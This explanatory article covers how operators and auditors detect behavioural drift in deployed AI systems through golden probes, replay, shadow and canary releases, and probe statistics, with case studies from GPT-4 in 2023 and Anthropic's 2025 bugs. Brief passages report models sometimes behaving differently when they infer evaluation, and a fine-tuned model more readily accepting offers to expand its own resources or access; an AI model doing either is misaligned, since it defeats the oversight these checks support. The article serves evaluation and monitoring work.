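# Frozen replay, golden probes and canary releases as detectors of behavioural drift in deployed AI systems

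## What changes in a deployed AI system, and the checks that look for it

A deployed AI system is one that people are already using, such as a chat assistant or a coding tool. Its operators keep changing it after release, and some changes alter how it answers. To detect these changes, operators and outside auditors use a few checks, most of them borrowed from software engineering. They repeatedly ask fixed questions, replay old conversations, run an old and a new version side by side, or let a few users try the new version first. Which changes a check can detect depends on where in the system they occur, so this section starts with the path of a single request.

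### One request and the layers it passes through

When a programmer asks a coding assistant why a function returns an empty list, the application sends the model the question along with a system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see), the earlier turns of the conversation, and settings such as how much the model should reason before it answers. Anthropic changed all three in its coding product Claude Code in the spring of 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4. On March 26 it shipped a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had sat idle for over an hour. On April 16 it added a system prompt line that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. None of these changes altered a model's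 name. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression from the prompt line, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them.

The application may also fetch documents or offer the model tools, such as a search engine. A rebuilt search index gives the model different material to work from. A router then picks a server. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

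Safety classifiers around the model screen requests or answers for prohibited content, and they differ between hosts. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that Microsoft's Azure service applies default content filtering to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own interface does not.

A provider can replace a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, without changing the model's name. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI rolled it back within four days. The model kept its generic label throughout (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*). A host can also store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory (quantization), which may change some answers.

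Finally, serving software and chips compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampler picks one. In August 2025, a misconfiguration on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally gave high probability to tokens that hardly fit the context, and a few people who asked in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. Changes to this layer can also affect output without a bug. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing only the inference software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

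The **served system** consists of the model weights, serving software and hardware, system prompt, settings, tools, memory and routing. A change's **affected region** is the set of inputs, settings and conversation states on which it alters behaviour, and these regions vary enormously in size. A new line in the system prompt reaches every request that carries the prompt. The bug in Claude Code's reasoning history affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour at some point, so a test that always opened a fresh session would have missed it however often it ran. A check's **coverage** is the range of inputs, settings, conversation states and kinds of behaviour that it exercises and scores. Much of the difficulty in detecting drift comes from the mismatch between coverage and affected region.

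### Drift, changed questions and chance

**Behavioural drift** is a change over time in how the served system responds to the same inputs. For outcomes that come in a few types, *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language-model systems safely, gives a simple measure:

$$D = \frac{\text{requests whose outcome differs between the old and the new version}}{\text{all requests in the fixed set}}$$

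An outcome here is the type of response a version chooses, such as answering, abstaining, escalating to a human or authorizing an action. Both versions must receive the same requests. A value of 0.03 means that 3% of requests now have a different outcome. The difference may be an improvement, so a nonzero value is only a reason to inspect those requests. The measure also does not detect a changed answer of the same type. If the system used to give the right dosage and now gives a wrong one, both responses count as "answer".

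Keeping the set of requests fixed distinguishes drift from a change in what users ask. Suppose an assistant refuses 30% of questions about medication and 1% of everything else. If medication makes up a tenth of the traffic, the overall refusal rate is 3.9%. If that share doubles during a flu outbreak, the rate rises to 6.8%, even though the system hasn't changed. A shift in traffic can also cancel out a real change in behaviour, leaving the overall rate flat.

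Chance is the other thing that looks like drift. A language model gives each candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the sampler converts scores into probabilities with a setting called temperature, $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two candidates' scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being chosen at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. That chance approaches 100% as $T$ approaches 0, and at exactly 0 the software always takes the top score, which is called greedy decoding. At ordinary temperatures, the same system can therefore respond differently to the same request. If it refuses a request with probability $p$ on each attempt, two independent attempts differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% when $p$ is 0.1 and 50% when $p$ is 0.5. A tester therefore needs a **null test** (also called an A/A test), which compares the system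 with itself, before drawing conclusions from a nonzero $D$.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not entirely remove variation between runs, though many test suites assume it does. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it there. If the two small numbers are added first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and their software chooses the order of addition to suit the batch size. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how a difference in the last bit can swap the top two tokens when their scores are nearly tied. The answers may then diverge, since the model builds each further token on the ones it has already produced.

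Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* is the usual reference for this explanation. It corrected an older account that attributed the variation to rounding combined with the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarizes the argument, the computation can be repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request joins. In the passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the lab names varying server load, and hence varying batch size, as the main reason nearly all such services can return different outputs for the same input.

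Besides batching, a server's reuse of stored computation for the start of a prompt can change the answer. *Same Request, Different Answer* shows this in experiments that sent every request alone and in series, which rules out the influence of other users' requests. Successive requests may also run on different chips. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows the combined effect in GPT-4.1, whose token probabilities for the one-letter prompt "x" kept fluctuating over two weeks.

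Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured how much answers vary when a prompt is repeated. He or she ran each prompt 20 or 30 times and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature 0 the ratio averaged 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI serves remotely, and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b on a local machine. At temperature 0.7 it was about 0.99 for both. The lowest possible ratio is 0.03 to 0.05, because a set of identical answers still counts as one distinct answer. Answers that differ only in the position of a comma count as distinct. This is a small single-author preprint, and its figures probably give a rough order of magnitude at best.

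Providers could offer exact repeatability, but it slows the system down. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that evaluation runs, safety audits and regression tests need it but many other workloads don't benefit from it, and so proposes switching it on per request. Outside testers can use only the settings a provider allows. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports that one provider rejects temperature 0 and accepts only 0.6. It also reports four cases in which documentation did not match measured behaviour. In one of them, the provider rejected a field for fixing the random seed, although its documentation said the field would be ignored.

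### Five checks

A **golden probe** is a fixed input, with a known good answer or scoring rule, that a tester repeatedly sends to the deployed system. A **probe set** is the full collection of probes, with its settings and scoring rules. The table compares golden probes with the other common checks.

| Check | Inputs | What it holds fixed | Do users see the new output? | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
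| Golden probes | Questions or tasks that the tester chose in advance | Inputs, requested settings, scoring rule | Not the probe answers, though the changed system may already be live | Provider, application developer, or an outside auditor with ordinary access |
| Frozen replay | Recorded conversations or agent runs | The recorded history up to the point where the tested version responds | No, when the tested version is still a candidate | Provider or developer, from their own logs; an auditor only if someone shares logs |
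| Dual run | Any inputs, sent to two versions | Inputs and settings, and usually the time of the test | No, unless one version is already live | Anyone who can reach both versions |
| Shadow deployment | Live requests, copied to a second version | The live request with its context | No, only the old version's output | Provider or developer, whoever routes the live traffic |
| Canary release | Live requests from a small share of users | The time period; the two groups of users send different requests | Yes, that small share does | Provider or developer, whoever routes the live traffic |

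A **shadow deployment** is a dual run on live traffic. The user sees and replies to only the old version's answer, so the test can't show how a conversation would have gone under the new one. A **canary release** does show this, but it exposes some users to any faults in the new version. It also doesn't allow answers to be paired exactly, because no request goes to both versions. Teams often use the two in sequence. *Safe model swaps & canary deploys*, from a personal guide by tonyx1998, recommends shadow traffic first and then a release to a small percentage of users, for a reworded prompt as much as for a new model. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a system for safety filters in which several unalterable versions run side by side and a central program decides which one handles each customer's request. Rolling back then only requires sending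 requests to a different version.

**Frozen replay** falls between artificial tests and live traffic. It is useful partly because hand-written tests represent real use poorly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* makes this criticism of handcrafted and adversarial prompts, and adds that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently.

Some engineers call a golden probe a "canary prompt", while others use "canary" for the first small group to receive a release, as Anthropic does in its 2025 postmortem. From here on, "canary" means only the staged release, and "golden probe" means a fixed question.

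### Why the version name is not enough

All this testing would be less necessary if people could tell from a model's name which system they were using. Ordinary software can be identified by a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. The hash changes whenever the file changes, so a security finding about a given hash stays attached to the right program. Ristea and Mavroudis define a stable name formally. Let $r(i;c)$ be the configuration that name $i$ leads to on occasion $c$. The name is stable over a context $C$, such as a period, region or group of users, if $r(i;c)$ is the same for every $c$ in $C$.

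They then tested the most detailed identifier they could find, a field called `system_fingerprint` that OpenAI returns with some responses and describes as identifying the backend configuration. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 fingerprints across six model names, always using the same prompt, seed, account, network address and a temperature of 0. The most stable name, a dated GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of responses. The undated name gpt-4.1 returned 223. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the field means and has marked it as deprecated, and a new fingerprint doesn't prove that the answer has changed. But the fingerprint changes so often that using it to detect real changes would produce constant alerts.

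Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights behind a model ID stay constant for the ID's lifetime, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change. If a stable ID starts to behave differently, it gives an infrastructure update as the most likely cause. Third-party routes add another layer between the caller and the model. A forum post, *The name is not the model*, describes two routes to the same reported Gemini version. One route cited a rule absent from its logged prompt in about a tenth of its refusals, and the other never did. A caller can't tell whether the model invented the rule or a hidden serving layer supplied it.

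Two audits in 2026 examined whether public documents fill the gap. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), covers seven providers that develop models and six that host them. Its "chain-of-custody" criterion has three parts. Public documentation must identify the version that went through the safety evaluation, the programming interface (API) must show which version is answering, and the provider must explain when a behavioural change triggers a new evaluation or narrows an earlier safety claim. None of the 13 providers met all three. The paper also reports four small probes of live systems. They examined safety responses that redirect the user without refusing, compared endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, compared languages within a single deployment, and repeated requests under deterministic settings for 30 days.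 The probes found variation in behaviour, but outsiders could not determine which mechanism caused it. They illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

Abraham and Bucknall (August 2026) scored seven hosts and nine companies that serve their own models. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience without corresponding public disclosure. Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics including version names, changelogs and the link between evaluations and served versions. One rater answered them using documentation and standard API access. A co-author then audited whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not rescore independently. The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

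The individual items are more informative than the totals:

- All nine expose versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which dated version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek's name `deepseek-chat` stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months.
- Eight keep a changelog. Only three or four (the paper's text and its score code disagree) document changes in the behaviour of existing versions.
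- Seven publish quantitative safety results. Only Anthropic names the exact version it evaluated, and the paper counts even that as partial.
- None gives outsiders a way to trace an API response back to the evaluation of the system that produced it.

The system card for OpenAI's GPT-5, the safety document that accompanied the release, doesn't link its results to the dated versions that developers call, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. It reports them under the names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The scores measure only public disclosure, so a company that scores zero may still keep meticulous internal records. Better labelling seems feasible, since the hosting service Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old ones available to query.

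That leaves outsiders with behavioural tests, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms of service that either explicitly restrict benchmarking or contain competition clauses broad enough to discourage it. An auditor may therefore have all the access needed to send golden probes but lack clear permission to do so.

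## Choosing golden probes

Golden probes detect a change only if they exercise and score the behaviour it affects, so choosing them is most of the work. A team usually lists the behaviours that matter, collects candidate items, fixes the settings and scoring, screens the items in a trial run, and then freezes the set under a version number. Poor choices can hide real drift or produce misleading reports of drift.

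### From behaviours to candidate items

A team should list the behaviours it wants to check before it writes the probes, or the set will cover only the behaviours that the easiest probes happen to test. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) suggest writing the list as "production contracts", which are rules with thresholds. For example, all output in JSON (a text format that other programs read) must be valid, or database code must pass more than 95% of its tests. The team then groups its probes by risk and scores each group separately. In a small trial, Chishti and colleagues put 25 prompts to seven Claude models by hand, three to five times each. Structured output changed often, while database and login code stayed stable. One database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. They read this as a hint of a silent infrastructure change, but with so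 few runs, chance explains it about as well.

Separate scores matter because a total can hide a shift. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots flatter users, fail to disclose that they are AI, or break other rules of social conduct. Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.5, the overall violation rate fell by about two points, but the rate of failing to disclose AI identity rose by 16.3. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) describes a preliminary run in which the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't move, although two had clearly shifted.

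Candidates can come from sampled traffic, past failures, written edge cases or public benchmarks. Traffic shows what users ask, in wordings that testers would be unlikely to invent, but most of it is of little use as probes. Huang and colleagues started with 1.4 million English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. A cheap model and then two stronger ones filtered these down to 1,047 candidates, and removing duplicates and misfits left 322. The researchers had to drop one of the ten behaviours on their list, suggesting another communication channel unasked, because they found no examples of it.

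Language models rewrote near misses to produce another 647 items. Seven annotators could not tell which queries were real, but the mix of topics differed. Small talk made up 47.8% of the real queries, while personal development made up 45.7% of the rewritten ones. Models' violation rates on the two halves correlated strongly (0.92), but some differed in level. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, had a violation rate of 39.9% on the real queries and 30.8% on the rewritten ones. A team that replaces sampled items with written ones halfway through a series could mistake a gap like that for drift.

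Past failures are worth including because a later update can bring a fixed fault back, but they skew the probes towards the weaknesses of the system that failed. All the real queries in *EUDAIMONIA* come from conversations in which ChatGPT had broken a rule. To avoid a test aimed only at ChatGPT, the researchers ran each query through models from three companies and added every rule that any of them broke. Some failures also happen by chance. If a system fails a request one time in ten, a request saved after a failure will usually pass on the next try.

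Written edge cases cover situations that traffic hasn't produced yet. In *PRISM*, Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026) describe a tool from their employer, Yellow.ai, which runs customer-service bots for businesses. A language model turns a bot's written requirements into scripted conversations. Some follow the normal course, and others include unusual tool results, tool failures, or rules that require exact wording. Each script includes canned tool replies, so a change in a customer database can't make a test fail. Simple bots got 23 tests on average and complex ones 112. The quality of the scripts is limited by the quality of the requirements. Chishti and colleagues concede that their own hand-written prompts have no principled guarantee of coverage.

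Public benchmarks come with answers, and outsiders can compare results on them. But they often don't closely resemble an application's real traffic, and a provider may have trained on them.

### Settings and scoring

A golden probe includes its settings as well as its prompt. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful, then tested whether it would decline options to expand its own resources or access. With reasoning on, it declined about as often as a copy trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off it declined 30 percentage points less often. An operator who probes only one reasoning setting therefore learns little about how the model behaves for users who get the other. The same applies to the system prompt, the tool definitions, the temperature and the route by which requests reach the model.

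Scoring methods differ in what they overlook:

| Scorer | Suits | Fails to notice | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a stored answer | Short factual answers, multiple choice | Changes in reasoning, tone or length that leave the scored answer alone | A correct answer in a new format |
| Rule checks by a program | Code, structured output, tool calls | Anything that no rule mentions | Harmless text that a rule forbids |
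| Similarity to a stored answer | Longer answers with a stable wording | A small edit that reverses the meaning | A good answer in different words |
| Judge model with written criteria | Open-ended answers, tone, safety | Errors in the judge's own blind spots, shifts within one category | A change in the judge |

Rule checks take little compute and are repeatable, but they test only what the rule specifies. Three of the Claude models that Chishti and colleagues tried returned empty JSON for a prompt with missing data, and a rule that required only valid JSON would have accepted it. Similarity scores can miss small but important differences, such as the one between "Take 10 mg twice daily" and "Take 100 mg twice daily". They are better for selecting answers for a person to review than for deciding which answers are right.

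A judge model needs its own tests. Kaplan's judge labeled the same 600 replies twice and gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Its labels also agreed with reviewers' on 96% of sampled replies that took a clear position. But when he gave it medical answers known to be harmful, it recognized only 77%. He argues that a judge's biases cancel out if the same judge labels the answers before and after a change, unless the change falls entirely within a blind spot. This is mostly true for the direction of a change, but less so for its size. If harmful answers rise from 10% to 20%, a judge that recognizes 77% of them will show a rise from 7.7% to 15.4%.

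The judge also has to stay the same. If it is a hosted model, its provider can update it, and the resulting drift will seem to come from the system under test. A team that keeps the raw answers can mark old and new ones again with a single judge, or later use a finer scale. Kaplan rescored his stored replies from 1 to 7, since a yes-or-no label can miss an answer that has become worse but is still acceptable.

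### Screening the items

Running each candidate item many times on the current system shows which ones are informative. If the system passes an item with probability $p$, the result of one attempt has variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=0.5$ and zero when the system always passes or always fails. Borderline items respond to much smaller shifts than items that always pass, which reveal only gross failure.

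Suppose an update weakens a skill slightly and lowers the log-odds of passing, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 0.5 on every item that depends on it:

| Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Drop in points | Attempts needed, relative to the 50% item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.8% | 12.2 | 1 |
| 95% | 92.0% | 3.0 | about 4 |
| 99% | 98.4% | 0.6 | about 20 |

In the table, the same disturbance produces a much smaller drop in pass rate near 100%, and this outweighs the lower noise there. Kaplan's results are compatible with this because they measure how large a drop must be to be detected. His questions could detect a drop of about 3 points when the model gave the desired answer 95% of the time, but only drops of 6.5 to 11 points at pass rates of 85% and 63%, because answers near 100% vary less. The table assumes an equal shift in log-odds, however, and an update that breaks a feature outright will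 show up at once on items that used to pass every time.

The best items by this measure may be poor representatives of what users need. A question can be borderline because it is ambiguous or because it is a riddle that no customer would ask. A medical assistant, however, should answer a question about an overdose correctly every time, and that question belongs in the set even though its variance is close to zero. It makes sense to keep both kinds of question and report them separately. Inputs designed to leave a model almost undecided between two answers are a more extreme kind of borderline item, and they are better suited to detecting change than to testing quality.

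Many ready-made items carry little information. Cacioli (2026, *Beyond the Mean*) ran 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a public multiple-choice exam for language models, ten times each on successive versions of two open models. Over half the items were at the floor or the ceiling. Of the rest, 34% improved reliably and 28% got worse between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, while overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. Comparing single answers at temperature 0 missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed and flagged 25% of those that hadn't.

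Ten attempts are still rather few for sorting items. An item with a true pass rate of 90% has a 35% chance of passing all ten and appearing never to fail. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), which applies the same approach to commercial models, uses 50 attempts, reducing that chance to about 0.5%. A team should also measure the baseline again after choosing its items, because selection favours items whose trial results were lucky or unlucky. Kaplan's preliminary run showed a drop of about 18 points in one behaviour. When he wrote new questions for that behaviour, the drop was 12 points.

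Someone has to read every question, because a badly worded one can't be spotted from the numbers. Kaplan required each question to have a right answer that no reasonable reviewer would dispute. If the answer depended on someone's authority, the setting had to establish that authority, since a user could claim it without having it. He also ruled out requests for things that a model can't do in a chat, such as sending an email. Each question appeared in six wordings to make the result less dependent on one phrasing. He counted the six as a single question in his statistics, because answers to paraphrases tend to be correlated.

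### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In the summer of 2023, many users suspected that GPT-4 had deteriorated. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this by comparing the March and June snapshots that OpenAI offered to developers. In one test, GPT-4 had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. It labelled 97.6% correctly in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

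All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that switched from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" would fall from 100% to 0% without losing any ability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and ran 500 composite numbers through the same models. Each was a product of two primes with no factor below 30, so its last digit did not show that it was composite. The March version almost always answered that the number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both were guessing. The step-by-step answers from March looked careful, but they listed the possible divisors without dividing by them.

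Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. On this version, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while that of the older GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 labelled 98.7% of the numbers composite, so its accuracy was close to the 50% it would have scored by always answering "composite".

The March score is harder to reconcile with guessing, because always answering "prime" would also earn about 50%. If the March version still got about 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. This is probably because of which composites were used. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range are divisible by 2 or 5, which can be seen from the last digit. They note that the March version recognized such numbers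 correctly. Although this is an inference from totals, it suggests that the two groups observed the same behaviour with different probes.

The problem with the code test was its scorer. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems from the practice site LeetCode and asked for code only. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered and passed the site's tests fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to wrap its code in the marks that chat windows use to display code, which made the program invalid. When the researchers stripped out everything that wasn't code, the pass rate rose from 52% to 70% between the two versions. In 2026, Chishti and colleagues still cited only the fall from 52% to 10%, as a case of drift without any version change, although the comparison was between two dated snapshots.

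A similar fault can make a model look better. In a test that combined GPT-4 with search software, exact matches rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one March example, the model found the right answer, but the software couldn't parse its format and returned an error message.

The critique never disputed that behaviour had changed. On the prime questions, the June version mostly did not follow the instruction to think step by step. The average length of its answers fell from 638 characters to 4, and Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the one-word replies. They also stressed that such a change can break a product even if the model keeps every ability it had. For example, a program that ran GPT-4's code unedited would have stopped working in June, even if the code was good.

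The paper's soundest result probably comes from an opinion survey, which can reveal drift without any right answers. The March and June versions of GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 27% of the questions. When the researchers ran each version twice, the two runs disagreed on 2.8% of questions for March and 7.0% for June. These repeated runs serve as a null test, and the change between versions is clearly larger than the change within them. The evidence does not support the claim that GPT-4 had lost mathematical or coding ability.

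Two easy precautions would have prevented most of the confusion. The first is to include items for every possible correct answer and report accuracy separately for each, since overall accuracy can't distinguish a new default answer from lost skill, even on a balanced set. The second is to score each reply both as delivered and after removing harmless formatting.

### Single questions and long conversations

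Most of the probes so far consist of a single question, but some behaviour develops over a conversation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots respond to users who are sliding into delusions or conspiracy theories. Another language model played the user for 20 turns, starting from one of 14 openers. One opener described elevators that stopped on whatever floor the user was thinking of. Graders marked each reply for harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help.

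Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 under the API name `gpt-5-chat-latest` in early October 2025 and compared the results with those from SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark run under the same name in mid-August. In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour about ten to one, and by October that ratio had roughly reversed. OpenAI states that the name points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so some change was to be expected, but its extent is surprising.

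The exact ratio is less reliable than the reversal. It relies on GPT-5 as the judge, and human graders put the October balance at only about 2.6 to 1. Nobody repeated either run to see how much the results from 14 conversations vary by chance. A difference in set-up seems unlikely to have caused the reversal, even though the August data came from a separate project, because ChatGPT-4o went through both tests and its balance hardly changed.

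The study didn't test whether single questions would have caught it, but its comparison of ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in the ordinary chat interface provides indirect evidence. The two models reinforced delusions and escalated the drama to a similar degree in the first few turns, then diverged sharply in the second half of the conversation. They suggested outside help about equally often overall, but ChatGPT-4o did so most at turn 4 and ChatGPT-5 near the end. A probe that ended after one reply would have missed most of these differences. Short probes would have been better for comparing ChatGPT-4o through the API and in the chat interface, because it behaved worse through the API from the outset but the gap had closed by the last few turns.

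Huang and colleagues found a similar mixture. They ranked 15 models by their replies to opening messages and again by their replies in conversations of two to five turns. The two rankings correlated at 0.73, so replies to opening messages give a fair idea of how models will rank in longer conversations. But they can mislead about individual models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, fell from sixth place to 14th.

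Long probes are harder to repeat because a simulated user reacts to each answer, so two runs soon contain different questions. Huang and colleagues avoided this by giving each model the real conversation up to a given user message and scoring only its next reply. This keeps the inputs identical, but it doesn't test how a model continues from its own earlier answers. A probe set can reasonably contain a few long conversations of each kind alongside many short questions.

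### Freezing the set and replacing items

Once the items pass screening, the team freezes them. The record should contain the exact inputs (including system prompt, earlier turns and canned tool replies), the settings, the number of attempts, the scoring rules, the judge's version and the pass rates from the baseline run. Any edit, even fixing a typo, creates a new version of the set, because a small change in wording can change the system's answer.

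A frozen set keeps results comparable over months, but it slowly loses relevance. Users bring new kinds of request, tools disappear, and facts go out of date. People also tune the system to the set, sometimes without intending to. PRISM does so by design. It reruns all tests daily, counts any new failure as drift, and has a language model propose edits to the bot's prompt until everything passes again. If each of 112 tests had a 1% chance of failing at random, at least one would fail on 68% of days. Chaitanya and Gundakaram report that 99% of daily runs had no failures, so random failures must have been far rarer than that. This also means that nearly every test already has the maximum score. Because the prompt has been fitted to these test conversations, a perfect score may overstate how well the bot handles others.

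Public items also end up in training data, which can quickly make a benchmark obsolete, as White, Dooley and colleagues (2025) warn in *LiveBench*. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *LiveBench* page, their benchmark regularly releases new questions, all with objective answers that need no judge model. However, a change in score may then come from the new questions rather than the model.

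A workable compromise is to divide the probe set into three parts. The first stays fixed, to show the long-term trend. The team rotates recent traffic and new failures into the second, say every three months. The third is hidden from the people who tune the system and used rarely, because each decision based on its results leaks a little information about its probes.

Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026 and kept their longer conversations private. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released that September, had the lowest violation rates on both the public and the private sets. The researchers take this as a sign that the progress isn't limited to the public queries. That seems fair, but the hidden items are of a different kind from the public ones, so the comparison can't show how much publication improved the public scores. Hidden items of the same kind would make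 it possible to measure that. An outside auditor also has to send every probe through the provider's servers, so the items stay held out only if the provider doesn't train on them or look for them.

Whenever items change, the team needs an overlap run, which tests the same system on the old and new items in the same period. Suppose the system passes 80% of the retiring items and 72% of their replacements. The eight-point gap exists because the new items are harder. If the system passes 69% of the new items a month later, its performance has dropped by three points, but a chart that joined the two series would show a drop of eleven. Plotting the series as separate lines, with the overlap marked, is safer than adding eight points to all later results, because the next update could change the gap by affecting only the new kinds of request.

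## Calculating what a probe set cannot see

How much of a change a probe set registers depends on how many of its runs fall in the affected region. Let $m$ be the share of real requests in that region, $q$ the share of probe runs in it, and $d$ the drop in pass rate there. Nothing changes outside the region, and the overall pass rate is an average over both parts, so

$$\text{drop for users} = m \times d \qquad\qquad \text{drop in the probe score} = q \times d$$

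Suppose that 10% of a support assistant's requests are in Spanish but only 2% of the probes are, and that an update lowers the pass rate in Spanish by 30 points. The overall pass rate for users falls by 3 points, but the probe score falls by only 0.6. If the set has no Spanish probes, $q$ is zero and the drop doesn't affect the score. Running the set more often would average out noise but still wouldn't test any Spanish requests.

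*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this case in an experiment on the external tools that AI agents call. The researchers recorded each tool's responses to a bank of test inputs, then substituted altered tools and checked them against random samples from the bank. For eight of the tools, 32 probes exposed the substitute 99.4% of the time, and 64 exposed it every time. For two others, no input in the bank triggered the altered behaviour, so the substitutes passed every check regardless of the number of probes, although they corrupted calls that agents made. The researchers also re-probed 59 real tools over eleven weeks and found that seven had changed their responses without changing their version numbers. The other 52 may also have changed on inputs outside the bank.

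A run that lands in the region can reveal the change only if it produces a difference that the tester can observe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check would miss a tool that secretly passes on a user's message history while returning the right answers. The scorer also has to register the difference, and every scoring method misses some kinds of change. The $d$ in the probe score is therefore the drop that the scorer registers on the probes, which may be smaller than the drop users experience. For instance, Spanish probes written by a tester may be easier than the messages customers type on their phones.

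### The chance of reaching the region

If each run lands in the region independently with probability $q$, all $n$ runs miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. The chance of at least one hit is

$$P(\text{at least one hit}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

When $q$ is 1%, 100 runs have a 63% chance of reaching the region and 300 runs have a 95% chance. For small $q$, a 95% chance takes about $3/q$ runs.

The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test has found no failures. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit this "rule of three" to Hanley and recommend it for series of more than 30 patients. They wanted surgeons to remember it when a report gives a complication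 rate of zero. By this rule, a tester with 300 clean runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. A service with a million requests a day could still have nearly 10,000 daily failures within that limit.

The limit applies only to the kind of request that the probes sample. Three hundred clean runs in fresh English sessions don't measure how the system behaves in Spanish or in sessions that have been open all day. The runs also have to be independent. A tester who asks 30 questions ten times each has 300 runs but has sampled only 30 questions, so the limit on the share of questions that the system gets wrong is closer to 10%.

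### Three bugs at Anthropic, August to September 2025

Anthropic serves its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach the models through the company's own API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. In early August 2025, some users began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the ordinary variation in feedback. In late August, after the complaints had persisted and become more frequent, it opened an investigation and found three separate bugs.

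The routing error came first, on August 5, and initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for inputs of up to a million tokens. The load-balancing change on August 29 made it worse, and the share of misrouted requests peaked at 16% on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted, and the sticky routing tended to keep them on the wrong servers. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and finished rolling it out across the platforms in mid-September.

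The second bug, a misconfiguration of the TPU servers on August 25, produced the stray Thai and Chinese characters, along with obvious syntax errors in code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

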